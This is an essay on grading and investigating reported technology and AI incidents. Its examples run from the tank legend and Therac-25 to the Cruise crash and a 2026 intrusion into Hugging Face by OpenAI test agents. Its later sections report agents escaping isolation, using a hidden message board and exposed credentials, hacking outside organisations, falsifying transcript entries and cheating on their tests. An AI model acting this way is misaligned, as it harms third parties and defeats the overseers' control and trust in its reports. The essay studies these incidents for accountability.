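Most stories contain several claims, about the event, its cause and its size, and each needs its own grade. A claim is *documented* if someone in a position to know has asserted it and there is further support, such as a second witness, a trace, or the fact that the admission embarrasses the person making it. It is *disputed* if people in a position to know contradict each other. It is *unsupported* if no such person has asserted it, or if one has but nothing backs it up. An unsupported claim may still be true. A claim is *false* if there is good evidence that what it describes didn't happen.

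### An event that was probably invented

In the usual version of the tank story, the US Army trained a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted the researchers' photographs perfectly, then did no better than chance on new ones. Someone noticed that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Lecturers and textbook writers have used the story for more than thirty years to warn students about badly chosen training data.

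Several people searched for a primary source for the tank story for over half a decade without finding one. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, then collected more than twenty versions of it. The earliest in print is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he retold the story in a book the same year. Later writers cite Dreyfus, each other, or no source. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, thought he might have found the original study in a report on a much-reused data set, but ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992.

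The story probably began with a remark from the early 1960s. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He recalled standing up and saying that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one, so the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. He was reporting only his own suspicion and didn't claim that anyone had confirmed it.

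Gwern thinks the speakers were probably Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Their group had studied a processing step that removes overall brightness from an image, which would have ruled out the shortcut Fredkin suspected. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. If Gwern is right, this would explain why the speakers couldn't publish the results that might have answered Fredkin.

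The later versions differ on almost everything else. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. The network responds to clouds, shadows, the time of day or, in a version that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told in 2011, a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The researchers discover the mistake within hours, or during a demonstration for the military. One man remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. A 2002 lecture at Rice University set the story in the 1991 Gulf War, with robot tanks firing wildly on overcast days.

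Gwern concludes that the story, as usually told, is definitely not real. That goes slightly too far, because the argument relies partly on Fredkin not mentioning any confirmation, and an old Army report could still turn up. But the story is unsupported, which is enough reason to leave it out of any list of incidents.

### A real event with an invented number

The Morris worm undoubtedly spread across the internet on the night of 2 November 1988. Programmers at several universities captured copies and took them apart, and Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, reconstructed its progress almost hour by hour. But the claim that it infected 6,000 computers is doubtful.

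The programmer Paul Graham writes in *The Submarine* (2005) that he was present when people came up with the figure of 6,000 computers infected by Robert Morris's worm. He says someone guessed that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected ten percent of them. Graham isn't a neutral witness, since he thanks Morris for reading a draft of the essay. But *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes much the same arithmetic. It traces the figure to press accounts, which reportedly took an estimate that ten percent of MIT's machines were infected and applied it to the whole network. The auditors objected that other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines.

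Graham adds that nobody could have counted the infections afterwards, because the remedy was to reboot the computer, which destroyed all traces. Eichin and Rochlis, however, report that the worm did leave some evidence. It deleted its own program file, but the system would recover the file if someone rebooted the machine while the worm was running. Its failed connections also left entries in the logs of most systems. Sites lost or discarded many of their logs, though, and GAO notes that no organisation was responsible for collecting a total.

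A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated that the 1988 Internet worm infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers. That may be too low, because a message from Stanford reported that the worm had reached "most of the campus UNIX machines" and put the number of those machines at about 2,500. Taken literally, that means more than 1,250 infections at one university. The evidence hardly supports a more exact figure than the "hundreds or thousands" of computers given in *A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley, 1988).

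Within months, the number was being reported with false precision. The abstract of *Viruses*, a February 1989 magazine article (Zalud, 1989), gives 6,200 computers and $96 million in disruption, and puts the worm in the wrong year. The Harvard researcher had estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. GAO wrote in its report that the worm had "reportedly" infected up to 6,000 computers, but the abstract on its website omits "reportedly" and lists the infection of up to 6,000 computers among the things GAO "found".

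The worm is documented, so it can stay in a count of incidents, but the figure is unsupported. If the Harvard range is right, the figure is two to six times too high and would inflate any estimate of severity based on it.

### A thought experiment retold as an event

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, he described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final order. In his account, the drone had been trained to prefer destroying the sites, so it responded to a "no-go" by attacking the operator. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May 'Kill' Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* continues his account. After the drone began to lose points for killing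 the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator was using to stop it.

This story does well on the first two checks. Its earliest source was recent and named, and few people were better placed to know what the Air Force had tested. But the reports all went back to one talk. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* recounts that on 2 June the Society added a notice to its website in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". The simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and the Air Force had never run it. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* quotes a similar denial from an Air Force spokesperson.

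The Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story. Hamilton's withdrawal is stronger evidence than the Air Force's denial, because his word was the only evidence for the test. The test did not take place.

Readers who see only the link to a corrected story can still get the wrong version. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator in Air Force Test* now carries the correction as an update, but its web address still describes a real test. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* has a new headline, but its address still reflects the original story.

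Retellings can also turn a deliberate demonstration into an unintended failure. A 2017 article described a neural network that had supposedly learned to tell wolves from dogs by looking for snow in the background. Gwern checked the article's source and found that the researchers had trained a bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice the flaw.

### Doubtful causes in Siberia and Libya

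In two other famous cases the doubt is mainly about what the software did.

Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary, was serving on the National Security Council in 1982. His 2004 memoir *At the Abyss* described a CIA plan to pass technology with hidden faults to the Soviet Union, including control software for a Siberian gas pipeline. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported his account before the book was published, and William Safire's column *The Farewell Dossier* (2004) brought the story to a wide audience. By Reed's account, the software changed pump speeds and valve settings until the pressure far exceeded what the joints and welds could take. The Moscow Times' *Farewell Dossier Wrong in a Big Way* quotes him calling the result "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space".

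Reed's position would have let him learn of the plan, but it is less clear how he would have known why a pipeline in Siberia exploded. In the Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region, the likely site, called Reed's account "rubbish" and blamed an explosion on poor construction. As a KGB officer, he had reasons to deny that the CIA fooled his agency. He did concede that there was an explosion, though he and Reed may have meant different ones.

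An explosion visible from space ought to have left records outside the Soviet Union. Yet Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, relies largely on Reed's recollections. Its researchers had found no government documents about the explosion and had filed freedom-of-information requests. Schneier (2005), in *Cold War Software Bugs*, wrote that a CIA article from 1996 "also describes this". An answer on the page *Did the CIA blow up a Siberian pipeline in 1982* objects that the CIA's disclosure lists similar plans and attempts but doesn't mention the explosion. Both could be right if Schneier's "this" meant the sabotage programme. In that case, the programme is documented, but the claim that software blew up the pipeline is disputed.

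The Libyan case depends on the wording of one passage, which ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar retreated. The panel wrote that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It gave the Kargu-2, a drone made by the Turkish company STM, as an example, and also mentioned other loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find something to strike. Because of the "or", the sentence would be true even if no autonomous weapon had attacked anyone.

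The panel also wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. This could mean that someone had set them to operate autonomously that day, or only that the model can do so. The Kargu-2 can also be controlled manually (KPBS, 2021), so a description of its capabilities would not establish how it was used. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) treats the passage as a report of possible use. Wreckage found in Libya is from a Kargu-2, but it shows only that the drone was there.

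Nor did the panel say that anyone had died. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn wrote that "if anyone was killed" it would probably be a historic first. The headlines differ in how much of this caution they keep:

- The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) keeps the doubt about autonomy, and the article tells readers that the panel had not reported casualties.
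- Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* keeps "may" but adds the killing.
- IFLScience's *An Autonomous Weaponized Drone Hunted Down Humans Without Command for First Time* presents the autonomous attack as a fact.

The AI Incident Database kept "Allegedly" in the title of incident 121, where it files The New York Times article with three other reports. The claims that an autonomous attack happened and that it killed anyone are both unsupported. The panel was in a position to investigate both claims and did not clearly assert either.

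| Claim | Grade | What could change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| A neural network learned the weather instead of tanks | Unsupported | A report from the time that describes the failure |
| The Morris worm spread across the internet in 1988 | Documented | Nothing likely |
| The worm infected 6,000 computers | Unsupported | Surviving logs from a broad sample of sites |
| The CIA planned to pass faulty technology to the Soviet Union | Documented | Proof that the CIA's disclosure was itself disinformation |
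| Faulty software blew up a Siberian pipeline | Disputed | CIA files, satellite records or Soviet accident reports |
| A simulated drone killed its operator in an Air Force test | False | Records of the test |
| A Kargu-2 was in Libya | Documented | Proof that the wreckage came from something else |
| A Kargu-2 attacked people there without human control | Unsupported | Data from the drone, or testimony from its operators |

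A count of harms should include only documented ones. Anyone who wants an upper figure can add the disputed claims, but should report them separately.

### Why these stories last

The tank story has most of the features that Gwern lists as typical of urban legends. It has a dramatic arc and a clear moral, it involves a respected institution, and people tend to hear it secondhand, in a class or at a conference. The story also survives changes to its details because the moral doesn't depend on them. A lecturer who forgets whether the photographs were taken by a satellite or in a field can make up that part, and students will still learn that training data can mislead.

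A vivid image also helps, such as the drone that turns on its operator or the fire visible from space. Numbers can help in a similar way. Graham says that reporters like definite statements and admits that he exploited this. His company guessed that there were about 5,000 shops on the web and got one newspaper to print the figure. It could then quote that figure to other publications and claim that its 1,000 users made up a fifth of the market. The guess was honest, he says, but it sounded much more certain in print, and someone who cites the newspaper doesn't see how rough the estimate was.

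A writer also risks almost nothing by telling a legend. In 1998 the programmer Neil Fraser told the tank story at length and then wrote, "This story might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter." That sentence protects the writer if the story is false, and the next writer can repeat the story without the disclaimer.

The people who could refute a story are often silent or easy to dismiss. The Army had classified Kanal's results, nobody had counted the worm's victims, and few Western readers would believe a KGB officer over a former Air Force secretary. By contrast, the institution involved in Hamilton's story promptly denied it, and he withdrew it within about ten days.

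These explanations fit the cases, but the cases are a poor sample because they are famous stories that somebody thought worth tracing. Plenty of forgotten rumours may have had an equally neat moral and vivid image, so we can't judge from these features alone how likely a story is to survive.

### The opposite error

A reader who has learned to recognise legends may start to reject true stories that resemble them. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich ran a project to recognise 54 classes of insects from photographs. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, with a single class in each box. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in patterns that differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, until a map of the image regions it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich, who knew the tank story might be apocryphal,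 was embarrassed to have made the same mistake.

His account is documented by the test above, even though it has the same moral as the legend and an image that is nearly as memorable. He was describing his own project, he could explain how the error arose and how he found it, and the story made him look careless. Implausibility is also a weak reason to doubt a report. Software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation machine, did give patients massive overdoses, and OpenAI's agents did break into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, though both incidents sounded far-fetched.

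A fictional event can have a mechanism that occurs in real systems. Hamilton's imaginary drone scored points in a way its designers hadn't intended, and real programs have done the same in less dangerous settings. Gwern's examples include an OpenAI agent that was rewarded for hitting targets along the course in a boat-racing game, so it went round in circles hitting them and never finished the race. The drone story should be removed from the list of events, but removing it gives no reason to think such behaviour is rare.

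Finding that a reported incident never happened also doesn't show how many real harms went unrecorded. Suppose careful checking removes five entries from a catalogue of 100. If one harm in a hundred is recorded, the estimate of total harms falls from 10,000 to 9,500. If only one in a thousand is recorded, the remaining 95 entries imply 95,000 harms. Checking the entries changes the estimate by 5 percent, while the choice between these two unchecked recording rates changes it tenfold.

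## Investigating an incident

Once a reported incident is confirmed, someone still has to find out why it happened and whether it had happened before, because the answers affect how the incident should count. A burn that a hospital files under "cause unknown" never enters a record of software harms, and a crash report that stops too early can leave out what the software caused.

A thorough investigation has six steps.

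| Step | What the investigator does | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Copies the logs and the state of the system before anyone repairs or restarts it | Facts that no later step can recover |
| Build a timeline | Puts events in order, using every source that recorded a time | The means of telling a cause from a consequence |
| Reproduce the failure | Makes the system fail again under controlled conditions | Proof that the suspected fault can do this damage, and a way to test the repair |
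| Test rival causes | Works out what each explanation predicts, then checks | The real cause, if the first plausible one is wrong |
| Look for earlier events | Asks other users and searches old logs, complaints and repair records | The pattern, so that each event looks like a freak |
| Publish | Tells everyone who runs the same system, then the public | A warning to the next victim, and the chance for outsiders to find mistakes |

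An investigation starts with preserving evidence, because the quickest repair often destroys it, as happened when people rebooted computers infected with the Morris worm. In early July 2026 OpenAI shut down an internal service that its agents had compromised and started a fresh copy, which held none of the messages the agents had left on the old one. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old service's storage first. Software can also remove or suppress the traces an investigator needs, as The Indian Express reported of AI agents in October 2026.

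A failed attempt to reproduce a fault is only weak evidence that the fault doesn't exist, because the fault may depend on something like how fast someone types, and an AI agent may behave differently each time it runs. A successful attempt shows that the fault could have caused the harm. Another fault might cause the same harm, so the investigator still has to test the alternatives.

Investigators can publish findings before they have a complete answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants investigators of AI agents to establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether its training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. Companies with legal deadlines of a few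 days have to report before they can know the cause. These early reports are useful if they separate what the company has established from what it is still checking.

### Six overdoses from the Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a radiation machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks that kept the beam off if the machine was set up wrongly. The Therac-25 relied much more on software to do this. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven Therac-25s.

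*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive overdoses from a radiation therapy machine, using lawsuits and regulators' files. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation).

| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | First explanation | Harm to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | None; AECL said the suspected fault was impossible | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
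| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | A faulty switch | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but probably much lower than in 1987 | "Cause unknown" | Chronic ulcer and dead tissue; needed skin grafts |
| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | An electric shock | Paralysis; died of complications five months later |
| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's test of the fault | A software fault | Died three weeks later |
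| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | A software fault, after a week of checking hardware | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

The patient in Marietta felt intense heat and said the technician had burned her. The technician replied that this was not possible. About two weeks later the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, noticed a matching red patch on her back, as though a burn had gone through her body. He asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and its engineers told him it could not. The hospital had disabled the machine's printout, so there was no paper record of the treatment.

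AECL investigated the overdose in Hamilton but could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch that sensed the position of the machine's turntable, and it redesigned that part of the system. It then told hospitals that, according to its analysis, safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold. But in its final report to the FDA, AECL wrote that it could not be firm about the cause.

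AECL's assurance that it had improved the machine weakened the next investigation. When a Yakima patient developed red stripes on her hip, the staff ruled out a reaction to chemotherapy and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. Slotted trays in the machine could have made the stripes, but the hospital had thrown them away by the time anyone recognised the reaction as abnormal. The physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed it was an overdose because of that assurance.

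Yakima also asked AECL directly. On 24 February 1986 AECL replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the damage, and that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". By then AECL knew about the injury in Hamilton and had received notice of a lawsuit by the patient in Marietta. Leveson and Turner report that Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler hospital, got a similar answer a month later. He said AECL staff told him they knew of no accident involving overexposure.

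When the first Tyler patient was hurt, three overdoses had already occurred across eleven machines, but hospitals elsewhere had heard only of a suspect switch. Each hospital was considering whether an overdose, which seemed unlikely, could explain a single injury. Three injuries together would have made an overdose much easier to believe, but only AECL was in a position to connect them.

After the second Tyler accident, Hager had two injuries on the same machine with the same error message, "Malfunction 54", which the other hospitals had lacked. He took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. She had typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then gone back and corrected it. After much practice, Hager found that the fault appeared only if he edited the prescription quickly. An AECL engineer who tried the next day could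 not reproduce it until Hager explained that the edit had to be quick.

At that speed, one part of the program registered the correction and another did not. The machine could then set its beam for X-rays while its turntable moved into position for electrons. X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times as strong because a filter on the turntable absorbs much of the beam, but in the electron position that filter was out of the beam's path.

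Once hospitals knew what to look for, they found earlier signs of the fault. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. The physicist Frank Borger traced this to the same software error, which the students triggered by editing in unusual ways. The Therac-20's separate circuits had stopped the beam each time, so nobody was hurt and the near misses had looked like a minor electrical problem.

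The Tyler fault did not explain all six cases. The second Yakima overdose came from a different error. The software skipped a safety check whenever a counter returned to zero, which happened on every 256th pass. AECL's quality assurance manager said changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this overdose, but AECL had not yet installed them. The new patient's striped burn led the hospital to re-examine the woman from 1985 and conclude that she too had received an overdose. An FDA official thought the Hamilton accident probably came from the same fault. Leveson and Turner consider it impossible to say which errors caused the first three overdoses.

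In March 1987, hospitals, regulators and AECL met and reviewed all six accidents. The hospitals asked for a printed record of the machine's actions to help diagnose faults, but AECL said the computer had too little memory. Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed and checked the software remains incomplete.

The count of six overdoses is also a minimum. American rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, and AECL could report only what it had heard about and believed. A GAO study cited by Leveson and Turner found that the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. That figure covers all medical devices and includes malfunctions that hurt nobody, so we can't simply multiply the six overdoses by a hundred.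 Still, the first Yakima case would have stayed "cause unknown" if the same hospital had not had a second accident.

### The Cruise crash report

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light. The impact knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the prosecutors' account in Local News Matters (2024), the car ran over her and stopped, failed to detect her underneath, then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

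Cruise's report to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, left out the dragging. A reader of that report would have seen only a collision that a human driver set in motion and that the software may have had little chance to avoid. But after the car had stopped, the software moved it again, causing further harm.

| | Cruise's first report | The full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| A human driver hits the woman first | Consistent with this | Yes |
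| The Cruise car strikes her | Yes | Yes |
| The car moves again and drags her | Left out | Yes, for more than 20 feet |
| What a reader would conclude about the software | Involved in a crash that someone else began | Failed to detect a person under the car and injured her further |

In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which spares a company from trial if it keeps to the terms. The agreement lasts three years (Claims Journal, 2024) and requires Cruise to send prosecutors annual reports. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* notes that prosecutors gave Cruise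 credit for a prompt internal investigation and its offer to cooperate.

NHTSA had separately fined Cruise $1.5 million that September for incomplete reports, according to a reposted news story, *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. These fines probably cost Cruise less than the other consequences. California suspended the company's licence to run its driverless fleet, and Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise replaced much of its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its workforce.

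NHTSA's reporting order covers injuries regardless of fault, so the crash had to appear in the agency's data under either version, and a count of crashes would have been correct. But the omission made the record misleading about the crash's cause and severity, which a researcher needs to know to judge the software. Someone checking only whether the crash was on file would not have noticed the omission.

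### Two reports on the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. Agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, then reached the internet and used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed there. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

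Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. On 19 July a security alert about different activity led OpenAI to examine its tests, and a day later it found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored. When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. The two companies needed to compare their records to be confident of the link.

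On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From the first warning signs in May to the response in July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the data from 7 July onwards |
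| Material | Its own systems, logs and staff, and contact with Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, the contents of the main message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Questions | How the intrusion happened, why safeguards failed, and what to change | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration |
| Main weakness | OpenAI was investigating itself | OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report |

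The reports agree on the main events. Both describe agents setting up a message board on 8 July, finding Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and entering the company's systems on 11 July. Both attribute most of the activity to an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. They differ on small details. For example, OpenAI counts 14 exposed credentials in the first find, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked, though both could be right.

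Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. That is more than half of the agents on the board but a small share of all the agents in the test, since OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands. These figures do not measure how agents that never found the board would have behaved if they had found it.

Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because OpenAI provided the data for both and its own report drew partly on the outside investigation. Hugging Face's records provide a better check because they come from its own side of the intrusion. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), Hugging Face used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

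#### What the outside investigators could check

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Those transcripts were suitable for studying how the attack worked, but they would overstate the share of agents on the message board that took part. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for contact with the board.

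They then tested how complete this larger set was by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that they could see a little over 90 percent of that activity. They also estimated the times of individual actions, because the transcripts gave only start and end times.

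Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts used as evidence. The falsified entries that investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators might have missed subtler ones.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

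They had no access to the research model that led the attack, so they could not rerun it to see whether it would behave the same way again. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access either. Shutting the model down was a sensible precaution, but for the time being it ruled out one of the main ways to test an explanation.

OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it supplied free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. It could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could state whether it had removed anything important without an agreed explanation, and they stated that it had not. In a footnote to METR's copy of the report, Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report. They stand by their conclusions, but a body with a legal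 right to the evidence would not have faced that pressure.

#### How far the motive can be established

An agent's motive here means the purpose that appears in the reasoning it wrote while working. Early accounts held that the agents' motive was to find answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's data for solutions that would let them pass the test.

The transcripts suggest a different main purpose. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, a flaw that the test's designers estimate affects 30 to 40 percent of its targets. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the final answers anyway. But they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents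 could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

This finding is better supported than an outsider's guess, because the investigators had the agents' unedited reasoning and found the same purpose in many transcripts. It fits some agents less well than others. One agent that coordinated much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test itself, and seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what causes its behaviour. Readers can check little of this themselves, because OpenAI allowed the published report to quote only thirty unedited snippets.

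There is therefore good evidence that the agents were trying to pass the test, and they probably cared more about the scorer than about the answers. Their willingness to attack another company to pass remains unexplained, because the outside investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training. One clue in OpenAI's report is that agents running the research model had trained when an earlier message board and unintended internet access were available, so they may have learned to look for both.

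#### The earlier warnings

OpenAI's report covers the weeks before the attack, most of which fell outside the joint investigation. Agents in training began leaving notes for one another in May, and on 13 May one of them used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the notes and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using a message board, but the staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

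An outage on 4 July prompted another investigation, which found that agents had taken administrative control of the shared service. OpenAI blocked the route they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the message board existed or what it meant, and agents had built a new one by 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That is fair, although the pattern is much easier to see after the attack. Like AECL, OpenAI had several related events in its records and handled them separately. A search in July for earlier cases would have linked the notes, the internet access and the interest in Hugging Face. Developers have since found further incidents by reviewing their logs, which suggests that OpenAI was not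 the only one to miss something.

### Investigating without the logs

Outsiders usually have to work from traces that software leaves in public. By mid-October 2026, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* listed five investigations of this kind. Some use activity found on urlquery.net, a public site for checking web addresses.

Investigators can sometimes use these traces to identify the task quite specifically. In one investigation, Transluce found two automated workflows analysing a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, and traced the work to a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI models. One of the workflows had split its code across 42 web addresses. But Transluce lists the model and its operator as unknown, as it does for a series of searches through five historical newspaper archives.

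In another case, Transluce named the models, which included Grok 4.5 and versions of MiniMax and GLM. They had tried to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during test runs, but Transluce could not establish that any had succeeded. A model's name also doesn't identify who was running it, since many companies and individuals can use the same model.

Transluce saw a resemblance between the attempts to hack into the website of Library and Archives Canada and the work of OpenAI's agents, but could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Similar behaviour is weak evidence of a common operator if other companies' agents are doing similar tasks with similar tools.

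Transluce told the Canadian government about the attempts on 28 September, about sixteen weeks after the second one. The Associated Press reported that the government had found no sign that its systems had been compromised. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. In Australia, by contrast, responsibility was settled when the prime minister said an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal and the company admitted its models had taken actions it did not intend.

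In the Canadian case, investigators could use the website's logs to confirm what the agents tried and whether it failed. They could check OpenAI's logs to see whether its agents made the same requests at the same times. Without a match or an admission, a catalogue can record the attempts as suspected agent activity, but the claim that OpenAI's agents made them remains unsupported.

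## Estimating how many incidents are missing

There are four ways to estimate how many incidents are missing from the record. A developer can search its full logs. A researcher can compare the record with a fuller source, measure how much two incomplete lists overlap, or adjust for recent incidents that have not yet been reported. Each method relies on assumptions, and if those are wrong, the estimate may still look plausible.

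### Searching the full logs

Developers that log everything their agents do can search the logs for incidents nobody noticed at the time. Several did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked into outside organisations.

OpenAI's review is larger, and its results have come out in batches. In the first, on 16 September, OpenAI published six incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, and put files on the public internet. OpenAI called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of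 agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Its new policy also covers incidents that harmed no one, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (AFP, 2026), so OpenAI's count includes events that a catalogue of harms would leave out.

Nine days later, Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, reported for Reuters that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September, by one person's estimate. The number was still rising. OpenAI disclosed four more in October. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

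The highest total so far comes from a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

| Date in 2026 | Number | What was counted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 3 | Break-ins by Anthropic's models during evaluations |
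| Mid-September | About 24 | Incidents OpenAI had found, on one person's estimate |
| 25 September | More than 15 | Incidents linked to OpenAI that anyone had made public since July |
| 26 September | Tens of thousands | Episodes under review at OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers |
| 16 November | More than 80 | Times OpenAI lost control of agents in testing, according to California |

#### Flagged episodes and confirmed incidents

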